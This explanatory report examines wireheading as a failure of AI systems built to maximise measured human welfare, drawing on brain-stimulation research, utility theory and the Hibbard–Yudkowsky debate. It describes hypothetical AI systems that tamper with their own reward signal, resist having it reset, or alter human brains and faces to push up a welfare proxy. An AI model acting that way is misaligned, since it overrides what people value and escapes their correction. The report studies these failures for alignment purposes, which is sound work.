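# Wireheading as a failure of systems that maximise human welfare or extrapolate human values

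## What wireheading means and how welfare is measured

Wireheading means producing pleasure, satisfaction or reward by acting directly on the state or signal that registers it, without the events that normally bring it about. This matters to people who design artificial intelligence. Suppose engineers give a powerful machine the task of making people feel as good as possible, expecting it to bring them better health, easier work and more time with friends. A machine that can act directly on people's brains, with electrodes, drugs or some better method, may produce more good feeling that way than by improving anything in their lives, and this would satisfy the task as stated.

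The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In the 1950s the researchers James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their own brains. The American writer Larry Niven based a fictional addiction on this idea in his novella "The Organleggers", which *Galaxy* magazine published in January 1969 and later editions call "Death by Ecstasy". According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), a detective in the story finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning. The man starved while an implant in his skull, a "droud", stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. In Niven's future such people, whom he calls current addicts or wireheads, have only themselves to blame, since everyone who gets a droud knows what will follow. The detective doubts that his friend chose this, and the mystery is whether somebody else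 wired him up and made sure that he could not get free.

### Three uses of the word

In the oldest use of the word "wireheading", people do it to themselves, as Niven's addicts do. Writers on AI added two more uses. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes an imaginary counter in an agent's head that shows how satisfied the agent is. If something turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied even though none of its goals have been met. An AI might do this to itself by seizing control of its reward signal, the number that its training pushes it to increase, and setting it to the maximum. Researchers also call this reward tampering. It could be harmless if the machine then stopped working, or dangerous if a powerful machine acted to stop anyone from turning the counter back down.

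An AI might also wirehead people. This can happen even when the AI's own reward signal works exactly as its designers intended, because pursuing its goal can lead it to alter human brains. This report is about that case, so "wireheading" without a qualifier means an AI doing it to people.

*Wireheading*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gives a narrow sense of the term, electrical stimulation, and a wide one: any method that yields "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while failing to bring about what people value. In the wide sense, cocaine, cigarettes and gambling all come close to wireheading. But calling the utility "counterfeit" assumes that the pleasure isn't really good for the person. A strict hedonist, who holds that a life goes well only in so far as it contains pleasure and lacks pain, would disagree. Defining wireheading by how the feeling is caused leaves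 that dispute open.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Much of the confusion around the topic comes from two meanings of "utility", which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate in *Back to Bentham?*. Felt utility, which they and other economists call experienced utility, is how good an experience feels to the person having it, moment by moment. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices.

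A smoker who craves cigarettes but hardly enjoys them may walk half a mile in the rain to buy a packet. Cigarettes therefore have high decision utility for her but almost no felt utility.

She is an idealised figure, but there is evidence for the gap she illustrates. In *Dissociating Wanting and Anticipated Liking from Consummatory Liking in Smokers*, Selby, Harrison and colleagues (2020) compared 20 heavy smokers (about 16 cigarettes a day) with 20 light smokers (about two a day, on about three days a week). Each participant attended two sessions, handling cigarettes, a lighter and an ashtray in one, and pencils and a notepad in the other. At the start of the sessions the two groups wanted a cigarette about equally. After handling the objects, the heavy smokers had a stronger desire to smoke than the light smokers and expected more pleasure from it, but when they smoked they did not report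 significantly more pleasure. Across all participants, wanting correlated very closely with expected pleasure (0.86 to 0.96) and less closely with the pleasure reported after smoking (0.44 to 0.83). This is modest support, because the sample is small and the difference in reported pleasure only narrowly missed significance. It fits the theory that Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which holds that in vulnerable people drugs strengthen the brain's "wanting" of a drug without strengthening the liking of it, though liking need not disappear.

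The third meaning belongs to decision theory. A decision-maker's utility function assigns a number U to every possible outcome, and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected number:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action. The formula has no term for feelings. A chess program may have a utility function that assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss without enjoying either.

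The instruction "maximise utility" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which kind of utility. To maximise the smoker's felt utility, the machine should put her in whatever state feels best, possibly with a wire in her brain, but to maximise her decision utility, it should bring her cigarettes. In the decision theorist's sense, an AI that "maximises utility" only acts consistently on some ranking of outcomes, which may have nothing to do with her.

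### The pleasure meter, from Bentham to Kahneman

The older sense of utility refers to how people feel. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, called pleasure and pain "sovereign masters" that determine what people do and point out what they ought to do. If he was right, measuring pleasure is the central practical problem of ethics.

In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine "continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual", subject to some error, and tracing it as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in a review that the book rests on the conception of "Man as a pleasure-machine". *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*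 (Baccini, 2025) reconstructs Edgeworth's aim as maximising pleasure over a given set of sentient beings. He gave each being a mathematical function with its own capacity for pleasure, which depended on its place in the evolutionary order. The functions were "quasi-Fechnerian", after Gustav Fechner, the psychologist who proposed that sensation grows ever more slowly as its physical cause grows stronger.

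Economists then mostly gave up on felt utility, for two reasons that Kahneman and colleagues describe and reject. The first was that nobody can observe another person's pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the experiences of loudness and warmth are just as private, yet psychologists can measure them because people's reports vary with the physical stimulus in an orderly and similar way. The same is true of reports of the pleasure of sugar water and the pain of electric shock. The second reason was that measuring pleasure is unnecessary, since rational people choose whatever will feel best and their choices therefore provide all the information needed.

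An experiment with cold water undermines the second argument. Volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. People seem to judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, giving almost no weight to its length, and they choose to repeat the episode they remember as better.

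Kahneman and colleagues therefore build the total from the moments. Write u(t) for a person's felt utility at time t, with zero as the neutral point. Their axioms are that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that raising felt utility at any moment never lowers the total, and that replacing one stretch by a better one always improves the whole. Together these hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by

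total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. This is Edgeworth's area, with a possible rescaling of the height. One corollary is that order does not matter: the total depends only on how much time the person spends at each level.

That rule is attractive for comparing two medical procedures, but it ignores what causes a feeling, which matters if the rule becomes a powerful machine's goal. If v(u) = u, ten hours at a steady level of 8 give a total of 80, whether the feeling comes from conversation or electric current. Kahneman and colleagues note that one can read total utility as the quantity a benevolent social planner would wish to maximise. However, they limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already identified felt utility as a relevant criterion, and they say that this does not cover all human outcomes. That limit is not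 part of the formula, so a machine given only the formula would lack it.

### What each measure records

Nobody has built the perfect hedonimeter Edgeworth imagined, so any real system would have to rely on an imperfect measure of welfare. The main candidates capture rather different things.

| Measure | What it records | How it can part from felt utility |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological reading | A bodily sign that usually accompanies a feeling, such as brain activity or a slight facial movement | The sign can occur without the feeling |
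| Momentary self-report | How a person describes their feeling now, for instance when a beeper prompts them | People can misdescribe a feeling or shade the answer |
| Life-satisfaction score | A person's judgement of their life as a whole, at the time of asking | A proud parent in constant pain may give a high score |
| Observed choice | Which of the available options a person took | People choose from faulty memories and forecasts |
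| Inferred preference | An estimate of what a person wants, built from choices, words or other behaviour | The estimate inherits every mistaken assumption behind it |

An example from Kahneman and colleagues shows how far choices can mislead. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten. He shows no preference between the toasters, so an observer who looks only at his choices would conclude that they are equally good for him. People with sound memories make milder errors of the same type. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, point out that people underestimate how much they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. As a remedy, they consider the day reconstruction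 method, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode and rate how each one felt.

The choice of measure depends on what one thinks welfare is. A hedonist will prefer physiological readings and momentary reports. Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction view, that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, will start from choices and inferred preferences. Proposals for value extrapolation go beyond people's current preferences to what they would want if they knew more or reflected longer. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. "Measured welfare" means whatever quantity a system uses, regardless of the theory behind it.

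### Maximisers, proxies and Goodhart's law

A maximiser is a system that picks whichever available action scores highest on its objective. It does not stop at a good enough score or favour the usual way of doing things unless its objective rewards doing so. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and every entry in the table above is a proxy for welfare.

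Proxies work because, in ordinary conditions, the same causes raise both the proxy and what it stands for. They tend to stop working when somebody tries hard to raise the proxy, because that person finds actions that raise only the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in the 1970s in statistics that governments tried to use to control the economy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

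Kahneman and colleagues describe a hospital trial that shows the mechanism on a small scale. Doctors performed colonoscopies on 682 patients and, for a random half, left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. Patients in this group rated the procedure significantly better afterwards. The researchers had a good reason for the trial, since a better memory might make patients more willing to return for another examination. But a hospital that aimed only to minimise remembered pain could use the same method, even though it adds to the pain patients experience.

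Wireheading can take two forms. A machine might interfere with the measuring instrument, so that the reading rises but nobody feels any better, or with the person, so that the pleasure is real and the reading accurate. Better instruments would help in the first case but not in the second, where the instrument already works and any failure lies in having treated felt utility as all that matters.

### Addiction, delusion and ordinary happiness

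Addiction is a pattern of wanting and acting in which a person has lost control over their use of something, while wireheading is a way of producing a feeling. The two often occur together, as in Niven's story. AISafety.info gives pumping people full of heroin as one crude way a machine could wirehead them. But either can occur alone. A gambler can be addicted even if all the thrills come from real card games. If a machine kept people in steady pleasure, with no lever to press and nothing to crave, they would be wireheaded without showing any of the behaviour that doctors use to recognise addiction.

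Wireheading differs from delusion because a wirehead need not believe anything false. She may know exactly where the electrode is and still feel wonderful. A husband who wrongly thinks his wife is faithful, by contrast, is happy because of what he believes, and the truth would upset him. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that feeds its user a convincing simulated life, is closer to delusion because the user's pleasure still comes from apparent events. The word "satisfied" can also mean either contentment or the fulfilment of a desire. If the husband wants his wife to be faithful, that desire is unfulfilled however content he is. A system that measures contentment will count him as well off, but one that checks whether his desire is fulfilled will not.

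Ordinary happiness is harder to distinguish from wireheading, because every pleasure is a brain state. The difference is what the pleasure depends on. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that tracks the needs of the moment. For example, salt tastes better when the body is short of sodium, and the enjoyment of food normally falls to zero or below when someone keeps eating past fullness. A wirehead's pleasure does not depend on circumstances in this way and can stay high while the body starves. Some cases fall in between, such as antidepressants. They act on the brain directly, but a patient who recovers on one usually still feels better at good news and worse at bad, and few people would call that patient a wirehead.

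## What brain stimulation does to pleasure and desire

Olds and Milner made their discovery by accident. In the early 1950s, at McGill University in Montreal, they were putting electrodes into rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep. Olds noticed that one rat kept going back to the place where it had received a pulse of current. According to the 2022 review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, nobody definitively verified where the tip of that rat's electrode was. An X-ray suggested that it was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus.

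### Rats at the lever

Olds and Milner then gave rats control of the current. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, each press of a large lever sent a brief current into the rat's brain for three hours, and for the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The researchers measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. According to SimpleStudy's school revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with septal electrodes scored 75 to 92 per cent with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

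The effect seen in four rats held up in much larger experiments. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of these sites and avoided it at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation. How fast the rats pressed depended heavily on the site.

| Electrode site | Typical presses per hour |
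|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain tegmentum | Up to 7,000 |

Olds wondered whether the rats sought the current or pressed the lever only out of a compulsion brought on by the small box, so he made them run a maze for it. Over four days, the average time for the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to 12, even though the rats had not yet received any current that day to motivate them. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another. The experimenters increased the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured much stronger shocks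 for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

Rats also neglected food. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints, Olds described a hungry rat that stopped where it received stimulation and never went on to the food. The 2022 review *Dopamine and Beyond* confirms that rats will pursue stimulation in preference to food and water. In the most extreme experiments, rats could press for food or for current during only a limited period each day, and some spent so much of that time pressing for current that they starved. The time limit matters because it forced the rats to give up one to get the other.

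All these experiments measure how hard a rat will work for the current. To learn how it feels, researchers needed subjects who could talk.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating the brains of people with schizophrenia in the 1950s. He thought schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion and that applying current to the brain's emotional regions might relieve it. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath reported that patients nearly catatonic with despair smiled, talked and giggled under stimulation, but that their symptoms came back when it stopped.

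Heath gave a few of his patients buttons so that they could stimulate their own brains. The best known was a 24-year-old gay man he called patient B-19. In one three-hour session, the man pressed the button about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds, and he protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave the man feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

There are serious ethical objections to this work. Heath was trying to cure B-19 of his desire for men as well as his depression. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* recounts that septal stimulation gave Heath's patients pleasure but did little for their illness. It adds that his team had little experience of implanting electrodes and that many early patients suffered complications such as infections and seizures. In an experiment that Heath's group published in 1963,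 a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this experiment as an obvious case of mind control and uses it to test a definition of the term.

The evidence also has a scientific problem, because most of what people repeat about how the stimulation felt comes from Heath, who was testing his own theory on his own patients.

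### Later patients

Today doctors use deep brain stimulation mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery under the skin. Some patients have had unexpected reactions.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. They gave her a device to control the current, and she found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report's account of what followed. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device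 to get a stronger current. At times she begged for help in limiting her access to it, but she always demanded it back after a short break. Over two years she also had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

It would be hard to call this woman happy. A better case for electrical happiness is a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, treated by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik in Tübingen, Germany. The man already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and needed a new battery. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety on a ten-point scale. At 1 volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they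 were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. He smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

They settled on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up, because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. The patient soon stopped coming for check-ups. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discussed the case. They thought that raising happiness this way was not necessarily unethical, but that the cost was high and there was no good evidence of benefit.

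Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt very happy with her stimulation even though her symptoms had not improved. Her psychiatrist ended the treatment on the grounds that providing happiness was not a doctor's business. Both doctors could measure felt utility by the patient's own report, but they declined to maximise it and judged the patient's good by something else.

Work on depression shows that the effect of stimulation depends on where the current goes. In 2005 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano reported on six severely depressed patients who had improved after stimulation of area 25, a small region of the cortex that is active when people feel sad. When the current first reached the right spot, one patient felt a sudden calm and lightness, like seeing the first shoots of spring, but the feeling vanished as soon as the current stopped. The lasting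 improvement came gradually, over months, and according to Mayberg it had nothing to do with euphoria. She compares it to taking one's foot off a brake. Schlaepfer, by contrast, believes that the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression, and he stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres within the reward system. Rats work especially hard for current there, yet he told Nautilus that his patients had never become even mildly manic, and that too much current only made them jittery, as if they had drunk too much coffee. If he is right, people do not necessarily become ecstatic when stimulated at a site for which rats will press a lever thousands of times an hour.

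### How Berridge separated wanting from liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan, with Morten Kringelbach and other colleagues, has developed the most influential explanation of why an animal would work so hard for something that may feel only mildly pleasant. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he agreed with most of his field that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produces pleasure. The main evidence was that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, as if it no longer tasted good.

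That evidence is ambiguous, because an animal might stop working for food either when it no longer enjoys the food or when it no longer wants it. Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on effort, and he found one in facial expressions. Babies relax their mouths and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Rats react in similar ways. An experimenter can put a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, so the rat does not have to seek anything.

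Drugs that disrupted dopamine did not reduce the rats' reactions to sweetness. Even rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine reacted normally to a sweet taste, although they no longer made any effort to eat. In the reverse experiment, which is closer to wireheading, the researchers used an electrode to promote dopamine release. The rats became intensely eager to eat but showed no more sign of enjoying the food than usual. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the motivational pull towards a reward, but not liking, the pleasure the reward gives.

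Later studies of people supported the same conclusion. Suppressing dopamine reduces people's reported desire for more food, cocaine or heroin, but does not lower their ratings of the pleasure. L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine, does not increase ordinary volunteers' ratings of pleasure. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15 per cent or more of patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities any more than before.

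Berridge's group traced liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" from the cortex to the brainstem. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, by extrapolation, about a cubic centimetre in a human. Tiny injections of opioids or certain other chemicals into a hotspot double or triple a rat's liking reactions to sweetness. The same injections just outside it, or dopamine inside it, can increase wanting without increasing liking. The hotspots also have to work together, since suppressing one while stimulating another prevents the extra liking. Much more brain tissue can therefore produce intense wanting than intense pleasure, and that tissue is easier to activate.

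Some evidence suggests that opioids play a similar part in human pleasure. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and scanned their brains. Naloxone reduced the pleasure of looking at erotic pictures more than that of seeing symbols of reward such as money. It also reduced activity in reward regions when the reward arrived, but not while the volunteers waited for it.

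An animal may lick its lips without feeling pleasure. Berridge writes 'liking' in quotation marks for the reaction because he thinks such reactions can occur without conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and holds that only verbal reports can establish that an emotion is felt, which would leave the rats' pleasure unknown. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011) instead defends the older inference from reward to feeling. It argues that if an animal's readiness to seek or avoid stimulation is no evidence of what it feels, there is no credible way to study animal feelings. But that argument supports only the claim that the rats felt something, not that a rat pressing 5,000 times an hour felt more pleasure than one pressing 500 times.

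### How much pleasure the electrodes gave

Berridge doubts that the electrodes gave much pleasure. In the 1960s researchers found that current at the sites rats worked to stimulate could also make them start eating, drinking or mating, even when they didn't have to work for the current. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges to have sex or drink. More recently, a German patient said, just after his nucleus accumbens electrode was switched on, that he had never visited Cologne's cathedral and planned to. He went the next day. On this account, B-19 may have pressed his button so often partly because each press renewed the urge to press.

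The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to people interested in AI. In *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), he imagines someone who goes to great trouble to find a black-market surgeon and ends up with an overwhelming desire to keep the current on, but no happiness.

This could happen, but the human cases do not show that it always does. B-19 reportedly described pleasure, and the woman with the thalamic electrode had erotic sensations along with her compulsion. When asked how he felt, the man in Tübingen gave his well-being the highest possible score, which is more direct evidence of pleasure than how often someone presses a button. Part of what he enjoyed was probably relief from anxiety, and his is only one case, but it counts against the claim that electrodes produce only craving. The evidence undermines the inference from compulsive pressing to great pleasure, especially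 for sites that act mainly on dopamine, but it does not show that electrodes never produce great pleasure.

The difference between wanting and liking matters for any machine that measures welfare by what people do. In one study that Berridge cites, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any effect. An observer who judged their welfare by their choices would have recorded a benefit they did not feel. Similarly, someone with a dopamine electrode could choose the current every time and give up anything else for it, with little pleasure. Their decision utility would be the highest the measure allows, while their felt utility might be close to zero. Since wanting is easier to produce than liking, a machine that maximised decision utility would have no reason to produce liking instead.

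People can also fail to choose things they enjoy. Alexander loved every moment of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, because he could not motivate himself to sit down and start writing.

A machine that measured pleasure accurately would target the hotspots instead of the dopamine system, and it would still be wireheading people. Alexander warns that going too far in the direction of liking may differ from ordinary wireheading only in where the probe is placed. Berridge's findings suggest that producing pleasure this way is harder than Niven's novella implies, because several small sites have to act together and experiments so far have mostly amplified an existing pleasure, such as a sweet taste, without creating one from nothing. But these are technical obstacles, and nothing in the evidence shows that a more capable system could not overcome them, so the problem remains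 even though the popular story about the rats is partly wrong.

### Tolerance and adaptation

The pleasure from brain stimulation might fade. A drug's effect can weaken with repeated use (tolerance), and people's happiness tends to drift back towards its usual level after a change in their lives (hedonic adaptation). If either applied fully to brain stimulation, a wirehead would soon feel ordinary again, and a machine built to maximise human welfare would gain little by wireheading people.

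Olds found that rats given an hour's access a day kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as he tested them, and one repeated the same pattern of responses every day for eight months. With unlimited access, the effect also depended on the electrode's site. A rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Animals with electrodes in the forebrain, however, seemed to reach a point where they had had enough. One with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had a single hour a day, and only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had access all day.

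Drugs that make stimulation more appealing can also keep this effect over repeated doses. Morphine makes rats work more readily for electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, and the 2023 review *Heroin and its metabolites* reports no tolerance to this effect after several weeks of intermittent and increasing doses.

However, these experiments all measured how much the animals worked, which is evidence of lasting desire. Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction implies that whether the pleasure lasts is a separate question. Berridge explains that repeated drug use can make some of the same brain cells both tolerant to the drug and more sensitive to it, through separate chemical processes. Tolerance tends to fade after a person stops taking the drug, but the sensitivity that drives wanting can last for years. A person could therefore want stimulation more and more while enjoying it less.

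There is little evidence from humans. Mayberg predicts that patients with electrodes in the reward system will end up demanding more and more current. The woman who tampered with her stimulator fits that prediction, but she may have done so because the old setting had stopped feeling good or because her desire for it had grown. The Tübingen patient's top score came from a single session, and he stopped coming to his appointments, so nobody recorded how a high setting would have felt after a year.

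Direct brain stimulation might escape ordinary adaptation. The pleasure of a new house fades partly because its owner stops noticing the house and comes to expect it, but the effect of an electric current in the brain does not depend on the person noticing it. Brain cells can still become less responsive to a constant signal, though a system that monitored them could adjust the site, strength or timing of the stimulation. Nobody has tried this in a person, so it is unknown whether it would keep pleasure high for years.

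## The argument from maximising measured welfare to wireheading

Doctors can produce pleasure with an electrode, yet hospitals do not wire up their patients for bliss. To expect this of an AI, one needs a reason why a machine built to help people would choose such a method. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. The machine's objective depends only on a state of people, such as their felt utility, or on a reading of that state, such as a smile or a survey score.
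2. The machine could produce the state or the reading directly, without the events that normally cause it.
3. Direct production reaches a higher level than ordinary good lives do, or costs less per unit.
4. The machine can find and carry out the highest-scoring option, and nothing in its objective counts against direct production.

If all four hold, the machine will choose direct production over ordinary good lives.

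In symbols, the first premise is U(o) = f(s(o)), where o is an outcome, s(o) is the state or reading in that outcome, and f turns it into a score. Two outcomes with the same s get the same score, whatever else differs. Kahneman and colleagues' formula for total utility has this property, since it scores conversation and electric current the same if they produce the same s. Adding the third premise makes the current the preferred option.

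The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or malfunctioning. It shows only that some option would score higher on measured welfare than ordinary good lives, and that option might not be electrodes or anything else people have thought of. Evidence that electrodes work badly therefore does not refute the argument unless every other direct method of raising measured welfare also works badly.

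### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of resource and must maximise total felt utility. An ordinary good life uses 10 units and has a felt utility of 60 on some scale, so the machine could support 100 such lives, for a total of 6,000. A stimulated mind uses 1 unit and has a felt utility of 100, so the machine could support 1,000 of them, for a total of 100,000.

If the population is fixed at 100 people, ordinary lives still give a total welfare of 6,000, while stimulating everyone gives 10,000. Stimulation leaves 900 units of resources unused, but these add nothing to the total. When there are enough resources for everybody, as there are here, the fact that stimulation needs fewer of them matters only if the population can grow.

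| Option | Cost each | Felt utility each | Total if numbers can grow | Total for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good life | 10 | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Strongly stimulated mind | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Faintly stimulated mind | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If the population can grow, total welfare depends on felt utility per unit of resource, which is 6 for the ordinary lives and 100 for the strongly stimulated minds. Even faint pleasure can then produce a higher total than ordinary lives. Minds with a felt utility of 10 are much worse off than people with ordinary lives, but the same resources can support ten times as many of them. With a fixed population, faint pleasure produces a much lower total, and stimulation must have a felt utility above 60 to produce a higher one.

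People could receive stimulation and still live ordinary lives. Suppose a life with both uses 11 units of resources and scores 100 for pleasure, while lying still with a wire uses one unit and scores the same. With 1,100 units and 100 people, the machine could give everyone either life and reach a total of 10,000, so any small advantage would decide between them. People who travel and play sports sometimes have accidents that interrupt their pleasure, which favours keeping them still. If the population can grow, stimulation alone gives a higher total, because the same resources would support 1,100 minds that do nothing but feel. In this example, people lose their ordinary lives because those lives use more resources and carry more risk.

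### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines emotions, chiefly "unconditional love for all humans", instead of laws that restrict their behaviour. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes the plan in a mailing-list debate with him. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as values.

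In a draft book chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario self-contradictory, arguing that the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

In his second reply, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two pictures apart from deciding which of them belongs in the category "smile". Any computer can do the first by comparing pixels, but the second takes information that neither picture contains. A superintelligence would easily notice the difference between a molecular smiley and a person's smile, but it might still count both as smiles.

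Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) shows how large the problem is. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all those images into smiles and non-smiles is a different category, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Each labelled example rules out half of the categories that remain, so any realistic number of examples leaves a vast number that fit them all. The machine must favour some of these over others, and nothing guarantees that it will favour the one its teachers intended.

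He illustrates this with a story that may be a legend, since he never found its origin. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. It correctly sorts all the photographs they had held back from training, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

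Hibbard answered that people face the same difficulty but still agree about most categories well enough to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for classifying things as humans do would learn the human consensus, and people clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human. Earlier in the debate, he had explained that he revised the plan in 2004. In the new version, one process would keep learning from people how to recognise happiness, with their agreement as its reward, while a second process learned how to bring happiness about. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might now make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

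Hibbard's point about recognition has held up fairly well. AI systems trained on human writing and images now classify most such cases much as people do, and few would call a molecular smiley a happy person. But people can check this agreement only on cases they have seen, and a powerful maximiser searches for the highest-scoring cases, which may be unlike any that people have labelled.

*Magical Categories* also contains a better argument, which assumes that the machine classifies as smiles exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it has advanced technology, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. These are human faces and the machine has classified them correctly, so more accurate recognition would not help.

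Hibbard's views continued to change. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he started from the difficulty of specifying human values. He has also designed a utility function meant to avoid such failures.

### From smiles to bliss

Smiles are a poor stand-in for happiness, so an obvious improvement is to make happiness itself the goal. In 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, worked out what this goal implies and welcomed the result. The contributor argued that people enjoy exploring and creating, but the enjoyment is a mental process, so a machine that can rewire brains could supply it without those activities. Direct stimulation would also use the least energy. A utilitarian machine should therefore use all available resources to make as many beings as possible and keep each of them in permanent, ultimate enjoyment. The contributor saw hardly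 any difference between this and the Christian Heaven. Even beings who preferred an environment to explore would not get one, because it would use resources that could keep more beings in bliss.

That is the version of the worked example in which the number of beings grows. One reader challenged this step, asking since when utilitarians had to multiply utility by the number of beings. Without the multiplication, the case for wireheading depends on how good the stimulation feels. The contributor and the critics of wireheading can agree about what the machine would do without agreeing on whether the blissful outcome would be bad.

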